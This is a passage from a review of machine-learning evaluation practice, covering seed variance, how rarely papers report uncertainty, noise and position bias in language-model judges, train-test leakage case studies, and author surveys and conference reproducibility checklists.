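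Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, compared this variation with the improvements that papers claim. They trained an image classifier 74 times with identical settings, and the middle half of its accuracy scores spanned 0.98 percentage points. When they ranked the published results on the same dataset, the typical gap between one model and the next was 0.86 points. For a reading-comprehension model that they trained 370 times, the spread was 1.20 points and the typical gap was 1.15.

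In research on search engines, *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) describes papers that declared one language model better than another by margins of 0.008 to 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the papers the study drew on had reported how changing the random seed affected results. When the researchers varied the seed on three tasks, the uncertainty was far larger than the average difference between methods.

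As in Krishnamachari's rule of thumb, the number of runs a team needs depends on how much its scores vary between seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, uses a similar calculation to show that detecting a 2-point gain takes about a hundred seeds for each method, and a 5-point gain takes 16. Those numbers imply a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is unusually high. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the same calculation gives four runs per method for a 2-point gain, although the true number would be slightly higher because the calculation gives too low an answer when there are so few runs. A hundred seeds therefore isn't a general rule, and a team can't know how many it needs until it has measured the variation.

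### How many papers report uncertainty

Papers at ICLR 2017 rarely mentioned confidence intervals or significance tests. Bajgar and colleagues searched the text of all 194 papers, at least 174 of which had a section on experiments. The phrase "confidence interval" appeared in 11 papers, and 11 others contained a term related to significance testing, such as "p-value" or "t-test".

That makes 22 papers, or 11%. The true share could be higher or lower, because some of these papers may have used the terms without doing the calculation, and the search would have missed any paper that gave a standard deviation or drew error bars without using a listed term.

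The largest recent audit, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. Only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The audit drew on 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, a language model narrowed them further to 522, and 29 specialists selected the 445 to review.

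A second specialist repeated the review for a random sample of 46 papers. Chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52 across all the questions, which is only moderate, so the true share of papers that reported uncertainty could differ from 16% by several points. The review would have to contain a great many mistakes for that share to be a majority.

These papers matter more than most because later researchers tend to copy how a benchmark's creators present their scores. But the figure is not direct evidence about papers that propose new methods and test them on existing benchmarks.

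Some groups of papers report uncertainty more often. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) audits 27 papers on one new kind of model and finds that 15 gave a confidence interval or significance test for their main results and 12 gave neither. In at least seven of the 27, researchers made choices about the design, metric or cut-off after seeing results, which a confidence interval doesn't correct for. In one of these, they added the headline metric after the original evaluation.

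In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) audited papers that used a language model as a judge. Anand collected 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, drew a random sample of 320, and found 227 that used a language model to compare systems. Of these, about 46% gave some measure of uncertainty.

| Audit | Papers | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajgar and colleagues | 194 from ICLR 2017 | "Confidence interval" or a testing term in the text | 11% |
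| Cavalin and colleagues | 345 on translation | A bootstrap significance test | At least 12% |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 that introduce benchmarks | An uncertainty estimate or test used to compare results | 16% |
| Anand | 227 with a model judge | Any interval, standard deviation or test | 46% |
| *Typed Decision Models* | 27 on one kind of model | An interval or test for the main results | 56% |

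The table can't be read as a trend, because the audits counted different things and covered different papers. Anand, for example, accepted any standard deviation, which the search of ICLR papers would have missed. The rates vary too much to support a single figure for machine learning, but even in the best group, more than four in ten papers reported no uncertainty for their main results. Some researchers argue that error bars aren't always needed, but few of these audits record whether authors made that argument.

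### Precise measurements of the wrong thing

Bean and colleagues covered uncertainty in their review, but they were mainly interested in construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A benchmark for "reasoning" has poor construct validity if models can pass it by remembering answers, and adding more questions of the same kind would only measure memory more precisely.

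Most of the benchmark papers (78%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of all the papers (53%) gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied partly on material chosen because it was easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing problems from the AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

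The way a benchmark is scored can make its results depend on a skill it isn't meant to test. About 81% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed used exact matching, at least in part, which gives credit only if the model's answer is identical to the expected one. About 21% required answers in a set format, such as a structured data file, so their scores could partly reflect how well models follow instructions. Bean and colleagues suggest testing that skill separately or letting the model try again.

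These findings required harder judgements than counting error bars. Specialists could reasonably disagree about whether a definition is contested or a task is realistic, which probably explains the moderate agreement between reviewers. Many abilities also have no agreed definition for a benchmark to use. The 47% that offered no evidence of validity are easier to criticise, because authors can at least explain why they think their test works.

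### When a language model keeps score

Using a model as a judge adds another source of uncertainty, because a different judge might have preferred a different system. Anand measured this effect and compared it with the gains papers claim.

Anand could convert 60 of the improvements collected from the audited papers to a 0-to-5 scale. The median improvement was 0.28 points. A quarter were 0.13 points or less, and a quarter were 0.63 or more.

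To find out how small a difference such tests can detect, Anand had nine judges score the answers of 42 systems to questions from several benchmarks, three times each. For a single run, the uncertainty in a system's score has three parts:

variance = A/questions + B/judges + C/(questions × judges)

A reflects how much the systems' relative performance changes from question to question, B reflects how much the judges disagree about which systems are better, and C covers everything else. Adding questions shrinks A and C but not B, so with one judge, some uncertainty remains however many questions the researchers ask.

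Extra questions sometimes help only slightly, as on MT-Bench, a popular set of 80 open-ended questions. With one judge, the smallest difference that Anand could reliably detect was 0.63 points with 30 questions and 0.54 with all 80. Seventeen of the 60 published improvements were on MT-Bench, and all were below 0.54 points, with a median of 0.17.

Some of the 17 improvements may still be real. The threshold accounts for differences between judges, so a smaller gain could reflect a real preference of the original judge. Anand's panel also included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, which increased the disagreement, and used a generic scoring guide. Switching to MT-Bench's own guide lowered the threshold only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.56 in a matched comparison with 30 questions. For most of the other 43 improvements, Anand had no measurements of the benchmark involved, so there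 is no direct way to tell how many of the 43 were too small to detect.

The usual error bar can also be too narrow here because it leaves out disagreement between judges. Anand calculated that resampling only the questions, as a careful author might, gives an interval that is too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8.

Repeating the evaluation would at least show how consistent a judge is with itself, but only 19.8% of the 227 papers stated whether the authors had done this. (A caption in the paper gives the sample as 92 papers, but 19.8% isn't a possible share of 92, and it matches 45 out of 227.) A human coder who read 30 of the papers without seeing the automated answers got 16.7%, against 20.0% from the automated coding. Anand considers 19.8% an upper bound because it includes authors who ran the judge twice only to swap the order of the answers.

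The order of the answers matters a lot when the judge chooses between two instead of scoring each one. Anand found that judges agreed much better on such choices, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median gain in 53 published comparisons of this kind was 7.0 points, so position alone could explain the whole lead of a method that always went first. Researchers can remove most of this bias by judging every pair in both orders, but only 15.9% of the papers reported controlling the order.

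## How papers split their data

All the scores discussed so far depend on the test data being new to the model. A better baseline, metric or confidence interval won't fix leakage, and readers often can't detect it from the finished paper.

### Five scans per patient

Suppose a team wants to diagnose a disease from scans and has five scans of each of 200 patients. It puts a random 80% of the 1,000 scans in the training set and the other 20% in the test set. For any test scan, each of the same patient's other four scans has about a 20% chance of also being in the test set. The chance that at least one of the four is in the training set is therefore:

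1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.9984, or about 99.8%

For each test scan, an average of 3.2 of the same patient's other four scans are in the training set. Scans of one person share features unrelated to the disease, such as the shape of the bones. If each patient has the same diagnosis in all five scans, a program could get nearly every test scan right by matching it to a patient in the training set and copying the diagnosis, but this method would be no better than guessing for new patients.

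The team can avoid this by splitting the patients instead of the scans. It puts 160 patients in the training set and 40 in the test set, keeping each patient's five scans together. The chance that a test patient also appears in the training data falls from 99.8% to zero. The test set still has 200 scans, but they come from only 40 people, so any bootstrap should resample patients, as in the readmission example.

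A random split is sometimes appropriate. If a hospital only wants to monitor patients whose earlier scans it already has, having the same patients in the training and test sets matches how it will use the program.

*On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* (Varga, 2026) examines a program by Liu and Szirányi that recognises rescue gestures in drone video. They recorded six people, split the data at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing, and reported more than 99% accuracy. Holding out even one of the six people would normally take about 17% of the data, so Varga infers that the same people appeared in both sets, although a rescue drone would mostly encounter people who weren't in its training data.

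Varga didn't rerun the experiment, so it isn't clear how far the accuracy would fall with new people. Varga also showed the paper's training curves to three language models, and all three responses suggested leakage. The agreement is weak evidence, because Varga had asked specifically about leakage.

### Other routes into the training data

| Kind of leakage | Example | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
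| No separate test set | Scoring a model on the examples it learned from | Set test data aside at the start |
| Preprocessing all the data together | Filling gaps in the training data with averages that include test records | Learn every step from the training data alone |
| Selecting variables on all the data | Keeping the variables that best match the outcomes, test outcomes included | Select variables after splitting |
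| Duplicates | Two copies of a record land on opposite sides of the split | Remove copies before splitting |
| Related records | Scans of one patient on both sides | Split by patient |
| Future data | Training on 2024 to predict 2022 | Test only on later dates |
| Variables that give the answer away | Using blood-pressure medication to predict high blood pressure | Use only what would be known at the time |
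| Settings chosen on the test set | Testing ten versions and reporting the best | Choose on validation data |
| Test questions in a language model's training data | A benchmark posted online, then collected with other web text | Write new questions or keep them private |

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) show in *Data Leakage in Notebooks* that selecting variables before splitting the data can make a model seem accurate when there is nothing to predict. They generated 200 records with 10,000 random variables and randomly assigned each record to one of two categories. No model can do better than 50% accuracy on new data of this kind. They then picked the 25 variables that best matched the categories, split the records and trained a model, which scored 76% on the test set.

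Among 10,000 variables, some will match the categories by chance across all 200 records, including those that later become the test set. If variables were selected using only the training records, the chance matches would not carry over to the test set.

The last row of the table is especially hard to check. Even when the training data are public, a search for exact copies can miss a reworded question. Researchers have therefore used a controlled experiment to study how leakage affects language models' scores.

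### Errors in 17 fields

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, looked for papers in which researchers had documented errors in their own field's use of machine learning. They found 20, from 17 fields including radiology, genomics and computer security. All 20 reported leakage, and together they identified errors in 329 papers.

The figure of 329 and the results below come from the July 2022 version of Kapoor and Narayanan's paper. Varga notes that the published version gives 294 papers from 22 reviews. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reports that the pair's running list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

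Kapoor and Narayanan consider their count a lower bound. They couldn't search systematically because different fields use different names for the same mistake, and the count excludes fields that nobody has checked. Most of the reviews they found examined only the text of papers, and some errors are visible only in the code.

Some of the 329 papers may have had other faults instead of leakage. The count includes all 30 papers from the computer-security review, and that review also reported unsuitable metrics and poor data quality. The figure is therefore safer as a minimum for papers with errors than for papers with leakage.

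The count also doesn't give an error rate for science as a whole. Eleven of the reviews give the number of papers they examined, and together they found errors in 297 of 487, or 61%. But Kapoor and Narayanan were looking for reviews that had found problems, so this percentage is probably much higher than it would be for a random sample of papers.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also tested whether leakage had changed the conclusions in one area of political science. Several papers had reported that complex models, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Of the 124 papers Kapoor and Narayanan started with, 12 predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared all their code and data. They found leakage in four of the 12, and these were the only four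 that claimed complex models were better.

Three of the four leaks came from the same source. Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) used a program to estimate the many missing values in their data. They ran it on the training and test data together and let it use the outcome, war or peace. More than 95% of the values in their test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no test values at all. Most of the test set therefore consisted of estimates that partly depended on the outcome.

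Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused the main dataset after Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in its missing values, so their data had the same leak. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) made a different mistake by giving their models some variables that recorded whether a civil war had begun or was under way.

Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leaks and kept the rest of each analysis as close to the original as they could. Three of the papers used AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

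| Paper | Metric | Best complex model, reported | Corrected | Best logistic regression, reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Wang | AUC | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

The complex models lost their lead in the first two papers and almost all of it in Wang's. Wang had also split the data without regard to date, so the models could train on years later than the ones they were tested on. When Kapoor and Narayanan tested only on years after the training data, the best complex model's score fell to 0.77, while the best logistic regression scored 0.80.

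The Kaufman case is a little different, because the complex model led logistic regression by only 0.003 to begin with. The bigger problem was that Kaufman and colleagues used a weak baseline, a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1% of the time. A rule that repeats each country's outcome from the year before is right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models beat it.

The corrected scores aren't good estimates of how predictable civil wars are. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warn against testing on data with 95% of the values missing, and the test set used by Muchlinski and colleagues contained only 19 outbreaks of war. The gap between 0.64 and 0.68 is therefore poor evidence that logistic regression is better. But the correction removes the original evidence for the papers' main claim that complex models were better.

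Kapoor and Narayanan also reproduced the leak in a simulation, where they deleted some values at random and filled them in the same way. The more data they deleted, the more accurate the model appeared.

### Which leaks inflate scores most

Some leaks matter much more than others. Roth measured the effects of many of them on 2,047 tabular binary classification datasets. For each leak, Roth compared the AUC of a correct procedure with that of a version with the leak added.

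| Leak | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Scaling variables using all the data | 0.000 |
| Using the test set to decide when to stop training | +0.008 |
| Copying test records into the training data, at a 10% rate | +0.013 to +0.026 |
| Replacing each category with its average outcome in all the data | +0.021 |
| Splitting at random when patterns change over time (14 datasets) | +0.023 |
| Choosing the best of ten model versions on the test set | +0.040 |
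| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | +0.016 or +0.045, depending on the experiment |

Roth found that scaling data before splitting it makes almost no difference, though textbooks often warn against it. Choosing models or seeds by their test scores did much more harm. The effect of duplicates depended heavily on the model, because some models memorise individual records more easily than others.

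The result for scaling is consistent with the civil-war case, where preprocessing ruined the results, because the program that filled the gaps in the civil-war data used the outcomes and scaling doesn't. In Roth's table, the one preprocessing step that uses outcomes, replacing each category with its average outcome, raised AUC by 0.021.

The ratio of variables to records also matters. Selecting variables before splitting added only 0.001 on ordinary datasets but 0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one variable for every ten records. Yang and colleagues generated random data with 50 variables for every record, which helps explain why the effect was much larger there.

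Roth's larger figures need more caution. When the leaky procedure chooses the best of ten versions, some of its lead is real, because the chosen version may truly be better than the random one used for comparison. Roth uses the effect of choosing among seeds as a measure of pure luck, and estimates that luck explains about 90% of the lead at typical dataset sizes. But Roth's two experiments on seeds gave very different answers. If the smaller one is right, luck explains less than half of the lead.

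The comparison itself also has a problem. With only one version to choose from, the leaky and correct procedures should do equally well on average, but the leaky one scored 0.021 lower and was ahead on only 20% of the datasets. Roth attributes this to noise, but noise should not shift the results in the same direction on so many datasets. The two procedures probably differ in some other way, so the +0.040 could be off by a similar amount. The near-zero effect of scaling seems more reliable, at least for tabular data, since Roth didn't test images or text.

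### A benchmark with a fixed split

One way to prevent leakage is to have everyone use the same carefully designed split. Researchers tried this in mass spectrometry, a technique for identifying molecules by breaking them up and weighing the pieces. Programs then predict the molecule from the resulting spectrum. MassSpecGym, a benchmark released in 2024, provides standard tasks and metrics, and a fixed split in which no test molecule closely resembles a training molecule.

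In *MassSpecGym in the Wild*, Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues (2026) checked how researchers used the MassSpecGym benchmark in its first year. Of 34 papers, eight used only the data and 26 reported benchmark results. At least 18 of those 26 (69%) had problems with their evaluation. These problems included software bugs and other faults as well as leakage, so the rate of leakage alone may be lower.

The fixed split covers only the benchmark's own data, and many teams also train on millions of other molecules. They typically remove exact copies of the test molecules but leave in near-copies. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, removing the near-copies too had a fairly modest effect, reducing a model's accuracy from 7.95% to 6.41%, or from 9.50% to 8.99% with a training set 20 times larger.

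Test data can also leak into training through a simulator. Some teams add simulated spectra to their training data, and the simulator may have learned from the test spectra. Liu and colleagues trained a simulator on the test data, had it produce spectra for the test molecules, and trained a model on the output. That model chose the right molecule from a list 47.0% of the time, compared with 40.3% when the simulator had not been trained on the test data.

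A method called FRIGID had a subtler version of this problem. Its developers, several of whom also worked on the audit, had trained one component on artificial spectra of molecules chosen because they resembled the test molecules, though they had excluded exact matches. After they replaced that component, FRIGID's accuracy fell from 18.29% to 9.05%. The new evaluation also included 474 spectra that the old one had left out, but these make up less than 3% of the test set, so they can't explain much of the drop.

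Using a different split can undo the benchmark's protection entirely. Khoo and Barzilay argued in 2026 that looking up the most similar known spectrum works better than machine learning. In one of their own splits, 95.3% of the test spectra came from molecules also in the training set, which makes the answer easy to look up. On the official split, Liu and colleagues found that an updated lookup method chose the right molecule 13.1% of the time, compared with 40.3% for their best version of a model called MIST. Several of them develop such models, so they have an interest in the result, and MIST was also trained on millions of artificial spectra. Still, a test made up almost entirely of known molecules can't show which method is better at identifying new ones.

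The benchmark also had its own leak. In the task of choosing a molecule from a list, the correct one was often written in a slightly different notation from the wrong ones. A program given no spectrum could use the notation to pick the right answer 99.7% of the time. Once Liu and colleagues wrote every molecule in the same notation, its success rate fell to 8.2%. They recommend that authors blank out the spectra and test again, because a model that uses the spectrum should then do much worse.

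Liu and colleagues have released a corrected version of the benchmark. On the task of generating a molecule's structure from its spectrum, they found that the corrections changed the methods' scores but mostly didn't change their ranking.

### Leaks that authors don't notice

Authors and readers can both see when a paper leaves out error bars, but leakage can go unnoticed. Authors can believe in keeping test data separate, think they have done so, and still break the rule in a line of code. They might then honestly answer "yes" to a checklist question about whether they kept the data separate.

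The civil-war papers show how long a leak can go unnoticed. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have found any of the four errors by reading the papers. Two published critiques of Muchlinski and colleagues' work missed the leak, and one of them, Wang's, relied on the leaked data. The leak was still there when Muchlinski's team released revised code.

Yang and colleagues looked for leaks directly in code. They wrote a program that traces how data moves through a notebook, a document that combines code with its results, and ran it on 107,603 public machine-learning notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub. It flagged at least one leak in 29.6% of them:

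| Leak | Share of notebooks |
|---|---|
| Repeated tests on the same data, with no separate final test | 18.5% |
| Preprocessing training and test data together | 12.3% |
| Overlap between training and test data | 6.5% |

The true share is probably higher. Yang and colleagues checked 100 random notebooks by hand and found leaks in 40 (95% interval about 31% to 50%). In the notebooks it could process, the program missed 19 of 59 leaks and raised only one false alarm.

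These figures don't apply to published papers, because many of the notebooks are homework or hobby projects. The rate was 33.0% for course assignments and 20.9% for notebooks in popular collections. Even tutorials had a rate of 16.2%, which is worrying because people copy them. Some authors may have kept separate test data where the program couldn't detect it. When Yang and colleagues corrected some notebooks, accuracy often changed little or not at all.

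The study is more useful as evidence of how hard leaks are to spot. The researcher who first checked the 100 notebooks got seven wrong, despite looking specifically for leaks. When a notebook preprocessed training and test data together, an average of 293 lines of code separated that step from the training it affected.

Authors can also inherit a leak from a component they download. Liu and colleagues found that several methods had reused a version of MIST whose predictions suggested that it had learned from test data. One method's accuracy was 31.75% with that version and 3.29% with a clean one. A bug in processing several spectra at once seems to explain part of the difference, since the suspect version scored 10.73% when given one spectrum at a time. Liu and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original training, so they can't confirm that leakage explains the rest.

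Kapoor and Narayanan want authors to fill in a "model info sheet" that explains why the test data couldn't have influenced training, why each variable is legitimate, and why the test data match the scientific claim. They argue that the sheet would have exposed all four civil-war errors. That seems plausible for the errors involving variables that recorded the wars, since the authors would have had to defend using them. But authors who don't know about a leak could fill in the sheet incorrectly, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody could check it without the code and data.

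A stronger safeguard is for someone else to hold the test data, as Yang and colleagues recommend when one organisation hires another to build a model. Competitions often withhold only part of the test data. In two popular contests on the website Kaggle, the organisers withheld the test answers but released the rest of each test record, and more than 55% of the notebooks Yang and colleagues examined preprocessed those records together with the training data.

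## What authors say about their own practice

Some researchers have surveyed and interviewed authors about their evaluation practice, because audits alone can't show whether authors neglect practices they endorse. Conferences also collect thousands of statements from authors through checklists.

### Asking authors about an audit of their papers

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, came closest to a matched comparison. They audited 30 papers and then asked their authors what they thought of the results.

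The papers came from the four leading security conferences over ten years and used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware. Arp and colleagues chose them to cover a range of topics, not at random, and checked each one for ten pitfalls. Some pitfalls occur in every field, such as weak baselines, unsuitable metrics, tuning on test data, and "data snooping", their term for leakage. Others matter most in security, such as testing a system only in the laboratory or ignoring attackers who try to fool the model itself.

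Two reviewers read each paper independently, then resolved disagreements with a third present. Before these discussions, their agreement was high (alpha = 0.83). When in doubt, they chose the milder label, and they didn't count a pitfall if the authors had corrected for it or narrowed their claims to account for it.

Every paper in the audit had at least three pitfalls, including TESSERACT, a paper about removing experimental bias from malware research that three of the auditors had helped to write. Sampling bias, in which the data don't represent the real problem, at least partly affected 90% of the papers, and data snooping affected 73%. More than half used unsuitable metrics.

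Some pitfalls are very hard to avoid. For example, nobody has a representative sample of the world's malware. Authors can still warn their readers about a pitfall, but they did so for only 22% of the instances. Arp and colleagues see this as a sign that researchers aren't aware of the pitfalls, though they accept that some authors may have deliberately left out the discussion.

The reviewers then contacted 135 of the authors, and 49 replied. All the respondents agreed that their own paper might have at least one pitfall, and on average they admitted to 2.77. That is fewer than the reviewers found, since the published percentages imply an average of at least four per paper across the whole sample, although the respondents' papers may have had fewer pitfalls than the rest.

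The respondents more readily saw problems in the field as a whole. 92% agreed that security papers often test systems only in the laboratory, and 69% that they often use unsuitable metrics. Most (62%) said that unsuitable metrics are easy to avoid, and the same share said this about tuning on test data. They were much less sure whether data snooping is easy to avoid, and 44% neither agreed nor disagreed.

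Of the 49 respondents, 46 had already read the audit. They were giving their opinions after experts had explained the pitfalls to them, and nobody knows what they believed when they ran their experiments. The answers on metrics look like the clearest case of researchers failing to do something they consider both important and easy, but they may not show that the researchers held this view at the time. An author who had never thought about metrics could easily have read the audit and concluded that the fault was simple to fix. The audit may also have made some authors defensive, which would have lowered the number of pitfalls they admitted.

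The two figures on metrics also come from different groups of papers. More than half of the 30 papers had unsuitable metrics, but the respondents had written only 13 of the 30. Those who called the problem easy to avoid may mostly have used suitable metrics themselves.

The survey may rest on fewer than 49 independent answers. Every percentage that Arp and colleagues give for agreement about a particular pitfall is a rounded multiple of 1/13 (62% is 8/13, for example). The average of 2.77 is 36/13, and 49 whole numbers can't average 2.77. Perhaps they combined the coauthors' answers for each of the 13 papers. If so, the 95% interval around the 62% runs from about 36% to 82%.

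### Faults that authors don't mention

In a later audit, *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) examined security research that uses or tests language models. They looked for nine pitfalls in all 72 such papers they could find from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Fifteen researchers took part, and two read each paper. They labelled a pitfall "likely" when they had good reason to suspect it but no proof. For example, they suspected leakage if the test data had been online before the model's developer stopped collecting training data.

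Every paper had at least one pitfall. These counts include the likely cases:

| Pitfall | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version of the model not given | 62 | 0 |
| Test data in the training data | 47 | 10 |
| Results from one model applied to others | 34 | 5 |
| Input cut short to fit the model's limit | 24 | 10 |
| Instructions to the model too vague, or not adapted to each model | 23 | 5 |
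| Model relies on irrelevant cues | 22 | 2 |
| Training on unchecked data from the internet | 20 | 0 |
| Unchecked labels written by a language model | 15 | 9 |

At least ten papers had the ninth pitfall, training on text that other language models had written, and none of them discussed it. Across all nine pitfalls, authors discussed 15.7% of the instances.

This figure is a little misleading, because authors wouldn't discuss the most common pitfall, which is leaving out the model's version. If they notice the omission, they can simply add the version. Excluding this pitfall raises the share to about 21%, close to the 22% in Arp and colleagues' audit.

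In 27 of the 47 papers affected by leakage, the leak was likely rather than certain, and only one of those 27 mentioned the risk.

Evertz and colleagues conclude that most of the pitfalls go unrecognised. That is probably true of some, but authors may know about a weakness and not mention it, to save space or avoid alarming reviewers. Evertz and colleagues also drew up their list after the papers had appeared. It is fair to include leakage, since warnings about it are much older, but it would be harder to blame authors in 2023 for overlooking the risks of training on text from other models.

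### Practices that researchers name in interviews

Interviews can avoid the problem of hindsight if researchers describe their practice without first reading a critique of it. For *Perspective of Software Engineering Researchers on Machine Learning Practices* (2024), Mojica-Hanke, Palacio and colleagues interviewed 14 researchers who apply machine learning to software engineering. Most were professors or senior researchers with many papers at leading conferences. The team also recorded the practices in 110 articles published at three of those conferences from 2011 to 2022.

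| Practice or aim | Interviews | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning hyperparameters | 78% | 20% |
| Having people evaluate the model | 64% | 4% |
| Testing the model in specific scenarios | 50% | 3% |
| Selecting data by quality | 42% | 3% |
| Calculating accuracy metrics | 28% | 65% |
| Comparing the method with others | 14% | 47% |
| Ensuring statistical significance | 7% | 15% |

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues see the upper rows as evidence of a gap between what researchers say they do and what they actually do, but the lower rows suggest that the interview percentages aren't a reliable measure of what the researchers endorse. Only two of the 14 researchers mentioned comparing a new method with others, and only one mentioned statistical significance. The rest probably took these things for granted or didn't happen to bring them up in conversations of about 50 minutes.

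The way the team asked also made a big difference. The interviewers took the researchers through each stage of a machine-learning project, which gave the researchers a natural opening to mention tuning. The team also emailed 769 authors of software-engineering articles one open question about the best practices they had used. Only 47 gave usable answers, many of them a few words long. Tuning was among the most common answers, but only 20% to 30% named it, which is close to its share in the articles.

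The interviewees were also describing their practice in general, not in one particular paper. The team recruited them separately from the articles and didn't compare each person's answers with that person's papers.

The 20% for tuning may also be too low, because the team counted only explicit statements in the articles and didn't look at the code and other materials released with them. Mukhtar and colleagues, who did search the code, found some discussion of tuning for the new model in 73% of papers on software faults. The papers they reviewed covered a narrower topic and a shorter period, but the difference is large enough to suggest that many authors tune their models without describing it in the article.

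Authors are less likely to leave a human evaluation out of a paper, because they would normally want credit for such expensive work. The difference between 64% and 4% is therefore better evidence that researchers value human evaluation but rarely do it. But not every article needs one. A program that predicts which files contain bugs, for instance, can be scored against the bugs developers later found.

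### What authors declare when they submit

Checklists tie authors' statements to particular papers, and they cover everyone who submits, including the kind of author who ignores surveys.

NeurIPS tried out a checklist on the final versions of its 2018 papers and required one with every submission in 2019. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, the organisers' account of the programme, authors declared for 87% of submissions that they had clearly defined the statistics they used to report results, but for 36% they answered that error bars were "not applicable".

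Authors marked error bars as not applicable in 36% of submissions. Some of these papers had no experiments, but many must have had them, because in 89% of submissions, authors declared that they had described how they ran their experiments. At least 25% of submissions must therefore have done both. Theory was the main subject of only 9% of submissions, so theoretical papers with a small illustrative experiment can't account for most of this overlap.

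These authors skipped the recommended practice and didn't claim to have followed it. They seem to have thought that the recommendation didn't cover their work.

"Yes" answers to many of the checklist questions were associated with a higher acceptance rate, and "no" answers never were. The organisers caution that a paper's topic or its reviewers' expectations could explain this. Careful authors may also write better papers in general. Of the reviewers, 34% said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate the paper.

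### Ten thousand forms from language-processing conferences

*Reproducibility in NLP* covers a similar checklist at four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. It analyses the forms for 10,405 submissions, excluding papers withdrawn or rejected without review. Overall, 62.7% of the answers were "yes".

Authors admitted to many omissions on the forms. Fewer than half said they had reported summary statistics, such as a mean and variance, or the number of settings they had tried in tuning. For 650 papers with new data, authors said they hadn't fully described how they collected it. Some authors ticked "no" when a question didn't apply, so the true number of omissions may be lower. Still, much of the gap seems to have been visible to anyone with access to the forms, even without reading the papers.

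The answers also depended on wording. At EMNLP 2020, the item on summary statistics covered how a model's expected score changes with the number of settings tried, which is demanding to report. A year later the organisers broadened the item to any summary statistics, and the share of "yes" answers differed by 27 percentage points between the two years. Someone comparing only the totals could easily mistake this for a change in practice.

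To see whether the checklist had improved reporting, the researchers compared authors' responses with an earlier audit of 50 papers from EMNLP 2018. Rates were higher in the responses for eight of ten items. However, outsiders had assessed the 2018 papers, while authors filled in the checklist for their own. If authors tend to give themselves the benefit of the doubt, the rates would have risen even if papers hadn't changed. The researchers saw little sign of further improvement over the period the responses cover.

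Papers with more "yes" answers had a higher acceptance rate, except for the 664 (about 6% of the total) with "yes" to everything. Their acceptance rate was between 3 and 10 percentage points below the average for their conference. The researchers suspect that some authors ticked every box to get through the form quickly. Most of the conferences required answers, so authors there could not just leave the form blank.

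Part of the difference may arise because answering "yes" to everything includes declaring that the paper describes newly collected data. Papers with new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 percentage points lower than those without, which alone would put them about 3 points below the overall average. Papers with "yes" to everything were about 7 points below it. The remaining 4 points fit the researchers' suspicion, but they could also come from some other difference between the papers.

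Results from the NAACL conference give the suspicion some support. NAACL let authors leave questions blank, and 89 left the whole form blank. Their acceptance rate was 24 points below average, the lowest of any group of reasonable size. Papers with "yes" to every question did better at NAACL than at the other conferences, perhaps because some of the least careful authors had left the form blank instead.

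### Public answers from EMNLP 2025

Unlike the earlier forms, those for papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 are public. Jinnath and Zhao collected all 73,922 answers. Authors in the main track answered "yes" to 57.8% of the questions and "no" to 11.3%, and marked the rest as not applicable.

The best-known results of their analysis, the contradictory answers and the missing reasons for "no", are weaker evidence about testing than they appear, because many of the form's 23 questions concern licences, ethics, human participants and the use of AI assistants. Only 2.8% of main-track forms had a contradiction in the section on experiments, compared with 9.5% in the section on datasets and other artifacts. Authors also gave fuller reasons for their "no" answers about experiments than for those in other sections. They most often omitted a reason when asked about the potential risks of the research, where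 17.1% of "no" answers had none.

One of the two questions that bear directly on recommended practice covers basic facts about the data, such as the number of examples and how the authors split them. Its section has the highest rate of contradictions, but these probably come more from how people read the form than from their data. For example, an author who used only an existing dataset might not have considered it an "artifact".

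The other question, about runs, combines whether authors report statistics such as error bars with whether readers can tell if a score is the best of several runs, an average or from a single run. An author who trained a model once and labelled the score as a single run might reasonably answer "yes". A high rate of "yes" answers would therefore not show that most papers measured their uncertainty, even if every author answered honestly.

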